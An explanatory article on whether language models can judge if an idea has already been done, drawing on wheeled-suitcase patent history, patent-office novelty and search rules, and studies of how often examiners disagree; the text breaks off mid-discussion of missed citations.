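# Can language models reliably judge whether an idea has already been done?

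## What it means for an idea to have been done already

A novelty judgement is a decision about whether an idea, invention or piece of research repeats something that other people have already made public. Patent examiners make these judgements, as do scientists when they review one another's papers, and people now ask language models to make them too. The prior art for a given date is everything made public before that date, whether in patents, papers or products. An idea is novel if nothing in the prior art disclosed it.

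AI systems also check whether ideas have already been done, often in bulk. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) found that many automated research pipelines use novelty checks to determine which machine-generated ideas go forward. Some of these checks consult earlier papers, but many more rely on what the model retains from its training or only rank the generated ideas against one another. Such a ranking cannot show whether the top idea was already published. Patent offices are also adopting AI. The European Patent Office (EPO) uses it to look for earlier documents, and epi Information's *Searching for prior art in the age of AI* described plans for a 2026 pilot in which AI would help draft office actions, the examiners' written decisions, while examiners stayed responsible for the outcome.

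### Search and comparison

Judging whether an idea has already been done requires finding the closest earlier work and then deciding whether it is the same idea. Either step can fail while the other succeeds, and the wheeled suitcase provides examples of both.

Popular accounts credit it to Bernard Sadow of the United States Luggage Corporation, who applied for a patent in February 1970 and received it in April 1972, as Google Patents' *Rolling luggage* records. Retrowow's *The first suitcases with wheels*, an enthusiast's history that gives patent numbers, goes back much further, to Theophilus Hokkanen, a Finn living in Manhattan. In March 1921 Hokkanen applied for a patent on a suitcase with two wheels on its underside, "conveyable on wheels so that it will not be necessary to carry them". Anybody who reads that line can do the comparison. The trouble lies in finding it, because Hokkanen's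 title was "Valise", and a search of patent titles for "rolling luggage" or "wheeled suitcase" will pass straight over it. Sadow's patent lists five earlier documents, and Hokkanen's is not one of them. (The examiner may have seen it and thought it irrelevant; the list does not settle that.)

Comparison can fail even when the right document has been found. Retrowow's short answer credits Helga Helene Foge and Hans Thomas Thomsen with inventing retractable suitcase wheels in 1972. Further down, the same page describes a 1929 patent by John Pinheiro of Oakland, whose wheels folded away when not in use, and counts it as a suitcase with retractable wheels. The short answer is therefore wrong, unless folding and retracting are different ideas. A harder case is the kit that an airline stewardess demonstrated at Bloomingdale's in New York in December 1949, which had two small wheels and a handle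 that travellers attached to a case they already owned. Retrowow decides that this was "not quite a suitcase with wheels", but a traveller pulling a case fitted with the kit might have considered it one.

Tests of language models differ in how much of this work they require. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) gives the model each research idea with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers on average, so it tests only how well the model compares the idea with those papers. A model could do well on this test and still be very bad at finding the papers itself.

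### The asymmetry of proof

One document is enough to show that an idea is old, but no finite search can show that an idea is new, because the next document might disclose it. Retrowow's history may have missed such a document. It calls Hokkanen's the first patent for a suitcase with wheels, but *Grip-truck*, on Google Patents, reproduces a patent for travelling salesmen's sample cases that has a lower number, and so an earlier grant, and is classified as luggage with built-in rolling means. If the classification is right, this patent shows that Hokkanen's was not the first, much as Hokkanen's showed that Sadow's was not.

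The EPO concedes in its instructions to examiners (*Scope of the search*, 2024 wording) that a search "cannot always be 100% complete", because every retrieval system is imperfect. Examiners try above all not to miss an anticipation, meaning one earlier document that already discloses every element of what the applicant wants to protect, and the EPO tolerates gaps among less relevant documents. Davies (1990), in *Generating New Knowledge by Retrieving Information*, distinguished searches that fail because the database never contained the document from searches that fail to bring up a document it did contain, and a better search engine helps only with the second kind.

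Patent law requires whoever disputes that an invention is new to produce the evidence. *The European Patent Convention for Foreign Practitioners*, by the law firm Hoffmann Eitle, explains that the convention defines "new" negatively, so an invention counts as new until somebody points to a specific earlier disclosure. This rule is sensible for an office that must reach a decision, but a search that finds nothing is strong evidence of novelty only if it would probably have found an earlier disclosure had one existed.

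Automated scoring can easily lose sight of this. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-generated research ideas, computes novelty as

$$s_{\text{final}} = 0.7\, s_{\text{sim}} + 0.3\, s_{\text{LLM}}$$

where $s_{\text{LLM}}$ is a language model's initial estimate and $s_{\text{sim}}$ goes up as the idea's similarity to the retrieved papers goes down. The benchmark's designers gave $s_{\text{sim}}$ the larger weight because they regard it as the objective part. But if the search misses the closest paper, measured similarity falls, $s_{\text{sim}}$ rises, and seven-tenths of that rise passes into the final score. The instructions for a judge (a language model asked for a verdict on novelty) in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) likewise make it part of the top score that "the search reveals no close substitute", alongside a requirement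 that the idea take a distinct direction.

*Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) shows how poor retrieval can inflate a novelty score. For one idea, the system retrieved mostly weak matches, treated them as a sign of little earlier work, and gave a novelty score of 9.79. Human experts recognised a known technique in a new field and gave the idea 5.67. For another idea, the system retrieved closely related papers and gave a score of 5.53, close to the experts' 5.50. Both cases were chosen for illustration, so they show how the error happens but not how often.

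### The date, the earlier work and the description

Liu and Zhai start from the principle that a paper is novel only relative to some body of earlier work. The same paper should therefore look less novel against a collection that covers more of its content, and less novel against a later collection than an earlier one. Robert Plath's cabin bag, with two wheels and a retractable handle, resembles a modern suitcase far more than Sadow's does, but Plath sought a patent for it in 1989, so it has no bearing on whether Sadow's was new in 1970.

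Whether an idea has been done depends just as much on which earlier work is included. A British company put a wheeled suitcase, the Rol-y-case, on sale in 1963 and filed for patents in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, so someone searching only American patents could easily miss it. In 1928 the traveller Anita Willets Burnham had her son fix pram wheels to her trunk, but she never sold or patented it. Whether her trunk counts as prior art depends on what the public could have learned about it.

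The verdict also depends on how generally somebody describes the idea. Sadow's can be put at three levels:

- A suitcase with wheels.
- Luggage with several rollers permanently on its bottom wall and a flexible strap on its upper part. This is the invention "in its most general terms", in Sadow's words.
- Luggage with a fixed carrying handle on top, rollers underneath, a loop on one end wall near the top, and a strap that threads through the loop and fastens back onto itself. This is the substance of Sadow's first claim, the numbered sentence that defines what the patent protects.

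The first had been done by 1921 at the latest. Neither Hokkanen's two wheels nor the Bloomingdale's kit establishes whether the second had been done, since Retrowow mentions no strap on either. The American patent office found the third new enough to patent, although the examiner had cited a 1962 patent for a combined luggage roller and hinge.

The EPO's *Generic disclosure and specific examples* states that a specific disclosure destroys the novelty of the general idea that contains it, but a general disclosure does not usually destroy the novelty of a specific version. For example, after an earlier document about copper, "metal" is no longer new, but every other metal still is. Almost any idea becomes new with enough added detail and old with enough removed. People who ask a model whether an idea has been done usually haven't chosen a level of generality, so a model that restates the idea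 more broadly or narrowly without saying so can reach either answer, even if it makes no mistake about the documents.

### Novelty, value and surprise

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea can have some of these properties and lack others. A meaningless string of letters may be new but worthless, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) points out, and Boden remarks that a computer could produce novel combinations forever without producing an interesting one. Commercial success is separate from all three properties. Inventors had patented wheeled suitcases before Sadow, according to the Hagley Museum and Library's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase*, but few of those designs reached the shops, and Sadow's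 was the first to attract wide interest.

Patent law also separates novelty from obviousness. Under the EPO's *Inventive step*, whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled person is considered only if the invention is novel. Moving a suitcase's strap two centimetres to the left might be new but would surely be obvious.

Research assessment defines novelty more loosely. *LigBench* does score novelty separately from an idea's overall rating, contribution and soundness, on the grounds that novelty requires a comparison with existing literature. But Schopf and Färber's five-point scale, which they built on peer reviewers' ratings, mixes novelty with importance. An idea earns a 4 for introducing aspects absent from existing work and a 5 if it might also open new research directions. A new combination of known methods gets a 3, "somewhat novel", even if nobody has disclosed that combination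 before. Liu and Zhai argue that, in practice, human reviewers' novelty scores are inseparable from their view of a paper's quality.

Whether an idea is new also depends on whom it is new to. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The thought is new to her, but Shakespeare had it four centuries ago. Boden calls newness to the person psychological and newness to the world historical. She qualifies the second with "so far as we know", which reflects the asymmetry of proof, since an earlier example could still turn up. According to Retrowow, Sadow probably also had his idea independently. Someone learning a subject may care mostly about psychological newness, but patents, publications and research funding decisions depend on historical newness. From here on, "new" means new to the world.

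### False "new" and false "old" verdicts

A false "new" verdict calls an idea new when earlier work already contains it. A researcher who trusts it spends months repeating that work, and Liu and Zhai add that automated systems waste computing time in the same way. With patents, much of the cost falls on competitors, because a wrongly granted patent blocks them until somebody pays to have it revoked. Business Traveller reports that Sadow's rivals broke his patent in court; whatever the grounds, they had to bring the case. Other false "new" verdicts do little apparent harm. Websites celebrated retractable suitcase wheels as new in 2015, though the South China Morning Post noted that an inventor in Chicago had filed a patent for them in 1947.

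An "old" verdict is false when no earlier work contains the idea. The person who had the idea may then give up a patent or a line of research, which also harms anybody who would have used the result. The mistake is easy to catch if the judge names the document it relied on, because whoever asked can read it and see that it describes something else. If the judge names no document, the idea may be abandoned without leaving a record that anyone could correct.

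### Precision, recall, macro-F1 and base rates

Two standard measures of a search's errors are recall, the share of the relevant documents that it finds, and precision, the share of its results that are relevant. If ten relevant documents exist and a search returns twenty results, six of them relevant, recall is 60% and precision is 30%. A search that finds nine of the ten has high recall, but it still fails if the document it misses is the only one that discloses the whole idea.

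The same measures apply to verdicts. If a judge assesses 100 ideas and 20 of them are really new, the base rate of new ideas is 20%.

| | Judge answers "new" | Judge answers "old" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really new | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Really old | 15 | 65 | 80 |

For the class "new", precision is 15 out of 30, or 50%, and recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 0.60 for "new" and 0.87 for "old". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the class scores, here 0.73. It penalizes a judge that always picks the more common class. A judge that answered "old" every time would be right 80% of the time, as often as the judge in the table, but its F1 for "new" would be zero and its macro-F1 only 0.44.

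Schopf and Färber chose macro-F1 because their classes differ in size. Of their 1,381 ideas, 436 have the middle score of 3 and only 75 have the lowest, "not novel". A model that always answered 3 would be right nearly a third of the time but would have a macro-F1 of about 0.10. The ideas all come from papers that researchers thought worth submitting to a leading machine-learning conference, so there is little reason to expect the same mix of scores in the unfiltered output of an idea generator.

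That matters because the same judge's precision changes with the base rate. The judge in the table correctly labels 75% of new ideas as new, but also gives that label to just under 19% of old ones. If half the ideas were new, 80% of its "new" verdicts would be right. If an automated pipeline instead gave it 1,600 ideas, of which one in twenty was new, it would label 60 of the 80 new ideas and 285 old ones as new, so only about 17% of its "new" verdicts would be right.

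## How patent offices decide whether an invention is new

A patent examiner has to answer the questions that the wheeled suitcase raised, because an applicant is waiting for a decision. Examiners therefore follow written rules on which earlier disclosures count, how closely a disclosure has to match the invention, and when to stop looking. In the United States they apply section 102 of the patent statute (35 U.S.C. 102), which the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) explains in a manual for its staff. In Europe they apply the European Patent Convention and the *Guidelines for Examination in the European Patent Office* (2026), the current edition of which took effect on 1 April 2026.

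### Which disclosures count

The USPTO's *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* (2013) lists the disclosures that can defeat a US patent claim: an earlier patent, a printed description, public use, sale, and anything else available to the public, in any country. The disclosure has to come before the claim's effective filing date, which is normally the day the applicant filed. An applicant who filed an earlier application for the same invention, in the US or abroad, can often keep the earlier date for whatever that application supports. Two claims in one application can therefore have different dates, and different prior art can count against each.

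Some prior art is still secret when an inventor files an application. An American application that another inventor filed earlier counts as prior art from its own filing date once the office publishes it, normally about eighteen months after filing. Even a search of every public document on the day the inventor files could therefore miss it.

In the United States, an inventor's own publication does not count against the novelty of an invention if it appeared within the year before filing. The European Patent Convention has no general grace period of this kind, so a conference talk the inventor gave during that year can destroy the invention's novelty in Europe but not in the United States.

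The EPO changed its treatment of commercial products in 2026. Earlier case law suggested that a product's composition or internal structure counted as prior art only if a skilled person could analyse the product and reproduce it. According to the law firm Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines*, a product on the market now counts as prior art, as does every property of it that a skilled person could determine, even if nobody else could make the product. For disputes about whether a sale took place, the EPO's *Notice from the European Patent Office dated 2 December 2025* (2026) replaced two fixed standards of proof with a single requirement that the deciding body be convinced the sale occurred.

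### What one document has to disclose

The American test for anticipation comes from a 1987 court decision, *Verdegaal Bros. v. Union Oil*, which the USPTO's *Anticipation* (2017) quotes. Every element of the claim must appear, "either expressly or inherently described, in a single prior art reference". The elements must also be arranged as in the claim, so a catalogue that shows a brake on one machine and a telescoping handle on another does not anticipate a machine with both. The reference can use different wording from the claim, since "identity of terminology is not required", according to the USPTO manual's text as reproduced by the patent advisory firm BlueIron.

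An element is inherent if the thing described necessarily has it, whether or not the document mentions it. Similarly, in Europe an invention is not new if a skilled reader can derive it "directly and unambiguously" from an earlier document. The EPO's *Implicit features or well-known equivalents* gives the example of a document that describes rubber in a use that clearly depends on its elasticity. That document discloses the use of an elastic material even if the word "elastic" never appears. But a document does not disclose well-known equivalents of what it describes, so one that describes a screw does not disclose a rivet, even if any engineer would swap them.

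An EPO appeal board ruled in decision T 1523/07, summarised in the EPO's *Taking implicit features into account*, that a document's implicit content is limited to what any skilled person would regard as necessarily implied, for example by general scientific laws. It does not include what that person would merely find obvious after reading the document. A reader who fills gaps with what the writer probably had in mind will therefore treat some inventions as already disclosed when legally they are not.

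The ban on combining documents also covers combining parts of a single document. Under the EPO's *State of the art under Art. 54(2)*, an examiner may not combine features from different versions of an earlier invention unless the document itself suggests combining them. The examiner may use a dictionary to interpret a special term, and must consider the whole document, including any earlier work it describes.

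The document must also be enabling: a skilled person must be able to make the invention from it without undue experimentation. The treatise chapter *Enablement Standard for Anticipatory Prior Art* illustrates this with a document that gives a chemical compound's formula but no way to make it. The skilled person's ordinary knowledge can fill such a gap. The document does not have to show that the invention works or what it is for. In *In re Schoenwald*, which the USPTO cites, an earlier document anticipated a compound without disclosing any use for it. A document that is not enabling can still help show that a claim is obvious.

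### Why a specific disclosure defeats a general claim

A patent claim covers everything that has all its elements. If even one such thing was already public, granting the claim would take away something the public already had. This is why, under the EPO's rule, a claim to "metal" is not new if copper has already been disclosed. The reverse does not usually hold, because disclosing "metal" does not identify any particular metal.

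American law applies the same logic. One embodiment in an earlier document is enough to anticipate a broad claim, but an applicant who wants that claim must describe and enable its entire scope. This can look unfair to applicants, because a paragraph that is enough to defeat a claim can be too little to support one.

Novelty is harder to judge for numerical ranges. Suppose an earlier document describes a process at 20 to 100°C and an applicant claims it at 62 to 64°C. The EPO used to treat such a range as new only if it was narrow, far enough from the document's specific examples, and not one in which a skilled person would seriously contemplate working. Marks & Clerk report that the 2026 Guidelines dropped these criteria, and examiners now ask only whether the earlier document clearly and unambiguously discloses the claimed range. So the same claim, compared with the same document, could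 get a different answer after April 2026 than before.

### Obviousness

The rule against combining documents applies only to novelty. If a claim passes that test, the examiner may combine documents to judge whether the invention would have been obvious to a person skilled in the field on the relevant date. European patent offices say that an obvious invention lacks an inventive step.

EPO examiners usually start from the closest earlier document, work out what technical problem the claim's remaining differences solve, and ask whether a skilled person facing that problem would have made those changes, not just whether they could have. American examiners identify the differences between the claim and the prior art, consider the ordinary level of skill in the field, and explain why someone with that skill would have combined or altered the earlier work.

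In both systems, the examiner has already read the invention but must judge it from the viewpoint of someone who hasn't. Hindsight makes many combinations look obvious, and competent examiners can disagree about whether there was a real reason to try one.

### Searching for a claim

An invented claim, with a filing date of 1 March 2024, shows how an examiner looks for prior art. It covers a travel case with:

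- **A:** two wheels along one bottom edge;
- **B:** a pull handle that telescopes into the case; and
- **C:** a brake that locks the wheels whenever the handle is fully in.

The examiner first works out how much this claim covers. American examiners give a claim its broadest reasonable interpretation consistent with the rest of the application. The USPTO manual *Prior Art, Search, Classification, and Routing* also tells them to notice what the claim does not require. This claim does not specify what the case carries, what it is made of or how the brake grips. The manual recommends sketching two or more versions that differ from the applicant's as much as the claim permits. One sketch might show a soft cabin bag with a rubber pad that presses on the wheels, and another a steel instrument case with a bolt that passes through the spokes. An earlier document that disclosed either would defeat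 the claim. In Europe, the 2026 Guidelines reflect appeal decision G 1/24, under which examiners always consult the description and drawings when they interpret a claim.

The examiner then chooses where to look. The USPTO requires examiners to consider domestic patents, foreign patents and other literature. They may leave one of these out only if they are reasonably certain, and can justify, that it holds nothing more relevant than what they have already found. They must also search other fields that share the invention's essential function, whatever the applicant calls it. The manual's examples pair a tea mixer with a concrete mixer, and a brick-cutting machine with a biscuit-cutting machine. For the travel case, an examiner might add pushchairs and hospital trolleys, which also need to stay still on a slope.

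Examiners search patents by both keyword and class. A search for "wheel", "handle" and "brake" would miss a document about castors, a draw-bar and a locking pad, so the examiner needs synonyms for each element. Even with synonyms, the USPTO says a text search alone is rarely thorough. Shapes and the positions of parts are hard to put into words, so examiners still browse all the patents in a class when keywords don't work. To support this, the USPTO and EPO jointly run the Cooperative Patent Classification, which sorts inventions into progressively narrower groups. An examiner who browsed the group for wheeled luggage could find the "Grip-truck" patent without guessing its title. According to the manual, examiners should take special care with other literature in very active fields, where patents may lag seriously behind invention.

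An older version of the EPO's *Effectiveness and efficiency of the search* also lets examiners skip parts of the collection where they have a negligible chance of finding anything relevant, such as documents from before a technology began to develop. This saves a lot of work, but examiners need to know when the technology began. For example, an examiner who believed that wheeled luggage started with Sadow would have skipped Hokkanen.

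Applicants often respond to a rejection by adding detail to their claims. The USPTO therefore wants the examiner's first search to cover the most detailed claims and, as far as possible, whatever the examiner expects the applicant to add later.

American examiners use a "Search Notes" form to list the classes, databases and other collections they searched. According to BlueIron's *MPEP § 719.05*, they date and initial each entry. If they update the search, they should cover the original databases, queries and classes again, which they can do only if the first record was good enough to follow.

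### When to stop

The EPO's *Search strategy* allows examiners to stop searching when they have found documents that clearly show the whole invention lacks novelty, apart from trivial or commonly known features. They may also stop when the chance of finding anything more relevant has become very low compared with the work involved. The EPO does not attach a number to "very low".

The USPTO considers a search thorough if the examiner has identified all the areas most likely to contain relevant prior art, and complete once the examiner has fully considered each of them. A complete search can still miss a document that already discloses the whole invention if that document is in an area that looked unpromising.

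The Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) lets an inventor seek protection in many countries through one international application. It requires the office searching that application to find as much relevant prior art as its facilities permit and to consult a prescribed minimum set of documents. The EPO's *End of search* applies the European stopping rule to these searches too, citing paragraph 15.61 of the PCT search guidelines.

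Training material for examiners at national offices is more practical. The European Patent Academy's *Final steps* (2024) has a checklist that includes whether the examiner has analysed the claims, used suitable synonyms and classes, read the documents cited in the application, and made use of other offices' searches for the same invention. An examiner who has searched extensively and found nothing relevant may stop for several reasons, among them that:

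- the same documents keep appearing;
- refining the strategy no longer brings up anything better;
- no viable strategies remain;
- an experienced examiner would stop at that point; or
- "Time has run out."

These reasons for stopping a search are not equally good evidence that an invention is new. If several different queries keep returning the same documents, the examiner has probably covered that part of the literature, though all the queries could share a blind spot. Running out of time is almost no evidence about what remains unfound. The Academy also describes a simple test of a search's recall. If the office has already published the application being examined, the search should find it, and if it doesn't, the search is still incomplete.

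### The search report and the claim chart

The examiner lists the most relevant documents and marks each with a letter showing how it bears on the claims. An X document is enough to defeat a claim by itself, either by anticipating it or by making it obvious. An X therefore does not prove that the invention had already been disclosed, since the document may only make it obvious. A Y document counts against a claim only when combining it with at least one other document would have been obvious to a skilled person. An A document is general background and does not count against the claim.

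A claim chart shows how the examiner got there. Suppose that the search for the travel case found four documents, all invented here:

- **D1**, a Japanese patent application for a camera case, published in 2015
- **D2**, an American patent for a cabin bag, granted in 2009
- **D3**, a pushchair manual, published in 2012
- **D4**, a 1931 catalogue page showing a trunk on a separate wheeled board

| Element | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
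|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Two wheels along one bottom edge | Yes: "castors" on the lower rear edge, paragraph 14 | Yes: column 2 | No: four wheels on a frame | No: wheels on a separate board |
| B. Handle telescopes into the case | Yes: sliding "draw-bar", paragraph 17 | Yes: column 3 | No: handle slides into a pushchair frame | No |
| C. Brake locks the wheels when the handle is fully in | Yes: lowered draw-bar presses a pad onto the castors and locks them, paragraph 21 | No | Yes: page 6 | No |
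| Category | X | Y | Y | A |

D1 anticipates the claim, although it never uses the words "wheel", "handle" or "brake". It would not anticipate the claim if it described the draw-bar in one version of the case and the locking pad in another, without suggesting combining them. It also would not anticipate the claim if it said only that the case "may have a brake", because the claim requires the position of the handle to work the brake. If the Japanese office had published D1 in June 2024, after the filing date, D1 would not be prior art for this claim.

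Without D1, the claim would be novel, because neither D2 nor D3 contains every element on its own. Together they do, so the examiner could still use them to argue that the claim is obvious. The argument could be that a luggage designer whose cases rolled away on trains would look at how pushchair makers had solved the same problem. The applicant might reply that a pushchair brake needs a rigid frame and would not fit inside a case. If that reply persuaded the examiner, the applicant would get the claim even though each part was already known.

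In response to D1 in the chart, the applicant might add a fourth element to the claim, such as a brake that releases when the traveller tilts the case. D1 does not mention such a brake, so it would not anticipate the new claim, and the question would become whether the claim is obvious. The USPTO encourages examiners to cite documents that the current rejection does not need but that would prevent later claims of this sort.

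### Judging research ideas the same way

Someone checking a research idea could use much of this procedure. They could list the idea's elements before searching, set a cut-off date, and require a passage from the earlier paper for each element it supposedly contains. Readers could then check an "old" verdict by reading the passages, and any element without a passage would show where the paper and the idea differ. For a "new" verdict, a record of the databases, queries and dates would let readers judge whether the search would probably have found an earlier paper.

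The fixed claim is the hardest part of patent examination to apply to research ideas. A patent applicant chooses the claim's wording and is bound by it, but a research idea is usually stated as a title or a loose paragraph, so whoever divides it into elements also decides how general it is.

Under patent law, an earlier document can show that an invention is not new even if the document's author never built it, provided a skilled person could have built it from the description. A published plan for an experiment might meet that standard even if nobody ran the experiment, but a scientist who wants to know the result would reasonably say that the work had not been done.

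The opposite mismatch is probably more common. Any real difference from each earlier document, however small, makes a claim new. If a researcher repeated a published experiment with a slightly larger dataset, and the dataset's size was one of the claim's listed elements, the idea would pass the patent test for novelty, but most colleagues would say it had already been done. Patent offices can use such a strict definition of anticipation because they test for obviousness afterwards. A novelty check for research that used only the first test would accept a great many trivial variations.

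## How often patent examiners disagree

Inventors who want protection in several countries often file the same invention at several patent offices, and each office makes its own decision. The offices apply similar tests for novelty and obviousness, so these applications show how often trained examiners find the same documents and reach the same decision. A language model's score against an examiner's citations is hard to interpret without that comparison. If a second examiner would match only a fifth of the first examiner's citations, a model that matches a fifth is not necessarily doing badly.

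### Different documents for the same invention

Wada (2018), in *The Choice of Examiner Patent Citations for Refusals*, compared the earlier patents that American, European and Japanese examiners used to reject claims. The sample covered 43,207 inventions, first filed between 2003 and 2010, for which each office had cited at least one such patent. For Europe and Japan, Wada used the documents that examiners had marked X or Y. American examiners don't use those letters, so software extracted the equivalent documents from the text of their rejections, excluding any they had listed but not relied on. Wada counted the American and Japanese versions of the same earlier patent as one document.

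The three offices produced 408,076 different pairings of an invention with a document cited against it. All three offices shared only 2.4% of these, and 86% came from a single office. Wada's counts give the following overlaps between pairs of offices:

| Examiners at | Documents cited | Also cited by the USPTO | Also cited by the EPO | Also cited by the Japanese office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO | 165,003 | – | 16% | 13% |
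| EPO | 121,617 | 22% | – | 24% |
| Japanese office | 188,595 | 11% | 16% | – |

Counting patents with partly shared content as the same document barely changed the result. All three offices then shared 2.5%. Overlap was smaller for inventions that spanned more technical fields, at least when Wada compared the technical classes of the documents. One possible reason is that examiners concentrate on different parts of a broad application.

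American examiners use the European search when they can see it. Their rejections match the EPO's documents more often after the EPO has released its search report than before, even after allowing for the filing route, the technical field and the year, though the increase is slight for inventions first filed in the United States. Matches become rarer as an American examiner issues further rejections, perhaps because the applicant has amended the claims by then. Since American examiners use the European search, some of the overlap in the table probably comes from one examiner reading another's report, and examiners who worked in isolation would agree even less. More overlap is not necessarily better, because an examiner who reuses a colleague's documents saves time but may miss something that a separate search would have found.

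Examiners seem to agree much more when they start from the same documents. *Comparative Patent Quality* (Chien, 2018) cites exercises in which the American, European and Japanese offices applied their own legal tests to the same application and the same earlier documents, and mostly reached the same outcome. In one exercise, the American and European offices agreed on all six cases. The sample is very small and concerns obviousness, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how examiners find and choose documents.

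### Different decisions on the same invention

Lemley and Sampat, in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, followed 9,960 applications that reached the USPTO in January 2001 and recorded their outcomes as of June 2008. The EPO had also granted or rejected a patent for 2,140 of these inventions. The two offices agreed on 69% of them; both had patented 1,143 and neither had patented 344. If each office had kept its grant rate but decided independently of the other, they would have agreed on 55%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.32.

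In most of the disagreements, American examiners granted an application that the EPO had rejected. This happened 525 times, while the EPO granted only 128 applications that were not granted in the United States. Some of those 128 may not have been refused, since applicants also abandon applications for business reasons.

A one-sided pattern like this could mean that the USPTO makes more mistakes or that it has a lower standard. de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Low-quality patents in the eye of the beholder*, tried to separate the two. They took 408,133 inventions that applicants had filed between 2000 and 2006 with at least two of the American, European, Japanese, Korean and Chinese offices. In their statistical model, office $j$ grants a patent on invention $i$ when

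$$c_i - s_j - b_{ij} + e_{ij} > 0$$

Here $c_i$ is the invention's merit, which is the same at every office, and $s_j$ is the office's standard. The term $b_{ij}$ adjusts for details such as the number of claims and whether the applicant is local, and $e_{ij}$ is random variation between examiners. Nobody can observe merit directly, so the model estimates it from the decisions of all the offices that examined the invention. A decision counts as a mistake if it differs from the one the first three terms predict.

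The offices reached conflicting decisions on 31.3% of the inventions. Different standards were enough to explain the conflict for 20.8% of all inventions, while for the other 10.5% an office departed from its own standard. By this measure, 1.2% of American patents and 9.5% of Japanese patents were mistaken grants. Japan had the strictest standard of the five offices, so more of its grants fell short of it, and the higher rate doesn't mean its patents were worse. By the same method, 59% of the American refusals in the sample count as mistakes, largely because the American standard was low enough that the model predicted a grant.

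The model also assumes that each office's examiners are right on average, and it found no mistakes where all the offices agreed. If every office missed the same earlier document and granted the patent, the model would count their decisions as correct.

### Differences between examiners in one office

Differences in national law cannot explain disagreement within a single office. Lemley and Sampat interviewed about two dozen current and former American examiners and supervisors, who said that supervisors mostly assigned applications within a technical subclass by the last digit of the serial number. This is close to random assignment. The data were consistent with that account, since experienced examiners did not systematically receive longer applications or ones with more references.

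Experience still made a considerable difference. Within the same technical unit, examiners with at least eight years at the office had a grant rate 11 percentage points higher than those with less than two. When they granted a patent, they were 13 percentage points more likely to have done so without first rejecting the application. They also cited about 1.7 fewer earlier patents per application (the average for all examiners was 5.75).

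Differences between individual examiners were larger still. The technical unit accounted for 18% of the variation in how many earlier patents examiners cited, and adding the examiner's identity raised this to 53% (both figures adjusted for the number of examiners in the model). These figures don't measure whether two colleagues would have cited the same patents.

Experienced American examiners were more likely than newer ones to patent inventions that the EPO had rejected, but experience made no difference to the grant rate for inventions that the EPO had patented. This comparison suggests that experienced examiners may be careless. However, Lemley and Sampat were reluctant to treat the EPO's decisions as correct, and they could not determine whether the newer or the more experienced examiners were closer to the right grant rate.

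Cockburn, Kortum and Stern, whose earlier work Lemley and Sampat summarise, linked examiners' identities to the characteristics of the patents they issued and to whether those patents survived in court, and concluded that "there may be as many patent offices as there are patent examiners". Feng and Jaravel (2020), in *Crafting Intellectual Property Rights*, found that differences between examiners also affected how valuable patents were and how often they led to litigation. Firms that specialise in buying and enforcing patents overwhelmingly bought ones that lenient examiners had granted.

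### Time pressure and missed documents

Lemley and Sampat quote an estimate that American examiners spent an average of eighteen hours on each application, including reading it, searching, writing decisions and answering the applicant. This work was often spread over three or four years. The office measured output in "counts", which examiners earned for a first decision and for closing a case, but not for searching.

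The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, surveyed a random sample of 3,336 American examiners, and 80% replied. GAO estimated in *Patent Office Should Strengthen Search Capabilities and Better Monitor Examiners' Work* (2016) that 67% of examiners had less time than they needed for a thorough search. In mechanical engineering, 37% had "much less" time than they needed, compared with 20% in biotechnology and organic chemistry. About 72% had worked unpaid overtime in the previous six months to meet their targets.

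Examiners also reported which kinds of prior art were hard to obtain and how often they searched for them:

| Type of prior art | Somewhat or very difficult to obtain | Always or often search for it |
|---|---|---|
| US patents and applications | 5% | 99% |
| Foreign patents | 32% | 67% |
| Scientific articles or presentations | 35% | 41% |
| Manuals, company websites and similar | 37% | 29% |
| Textbooks | 42% | 13% |
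| Foreign-language literature other than patents | 51% | 20% |

For foreign patents and foreign-language literature, GAO found a statistical link between difficulty and how often examiners searched them. Ninety-eight percent of examiners said US patents were always or often the most relevant documents they considered. That may be true in many fields, but examiners who rarely search textbooks are not well placed to know what they would have found there.

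Examiners' citations show the same lean towards patents. In a guest post that Rantanen published on the patent-law blog Patently-O, Chien reported that papers, manuals and other non-patent literature made up 3.2% of the prior art that American examiners relied on in a random sample, compared with 20% at the EPO. Chien also looked at 906 American patents that the USPTO's appeal board had invalidated. The original examiners had cited non-patent literature 13% of the time, and the board's judges 41%. However, challengers supply the documents in those proceedings, and people challenge only patents worth fighting over. An outsider supplied one of the documents that defeated a well-known patent on podcasting, an unpublished master's thesis from MIT.

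Applicants in the United States must disclose any relevant prior art they know of. Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat, whose study Wada describes, collected rejections by hand and found that examiners relied on documents from their own searches rather than on those the applicant disclosed. Irrelevant references may be one reason. In GAO's survey, 88% of examiners said they received them at least sometimes, and applicants generally do not have to explain why they have listed a document.

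The law professors Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman have argued that patent examiners should get more time, and they took the proposal to congressional staff in 2019, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). IPWatchdog called their conclusion about time "seemingly innocuous" but objected to the premise that the patent office issues many bad patents.

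Lei and Wright (2009), in *Why Weak Patents?*, doubted that a shortage of time was the main problem. They studied American patents, filed between 1990 and 1995, whose owners had also applied to the EPO. For each one, a language-processing program retrieved earlier patents that resembled it but that the American examiner had not cited. They called these "missed" patents and calculated

$$\text{share missed} = \frac{\text{missed}}{\text{missed} + \text{cited}}$$

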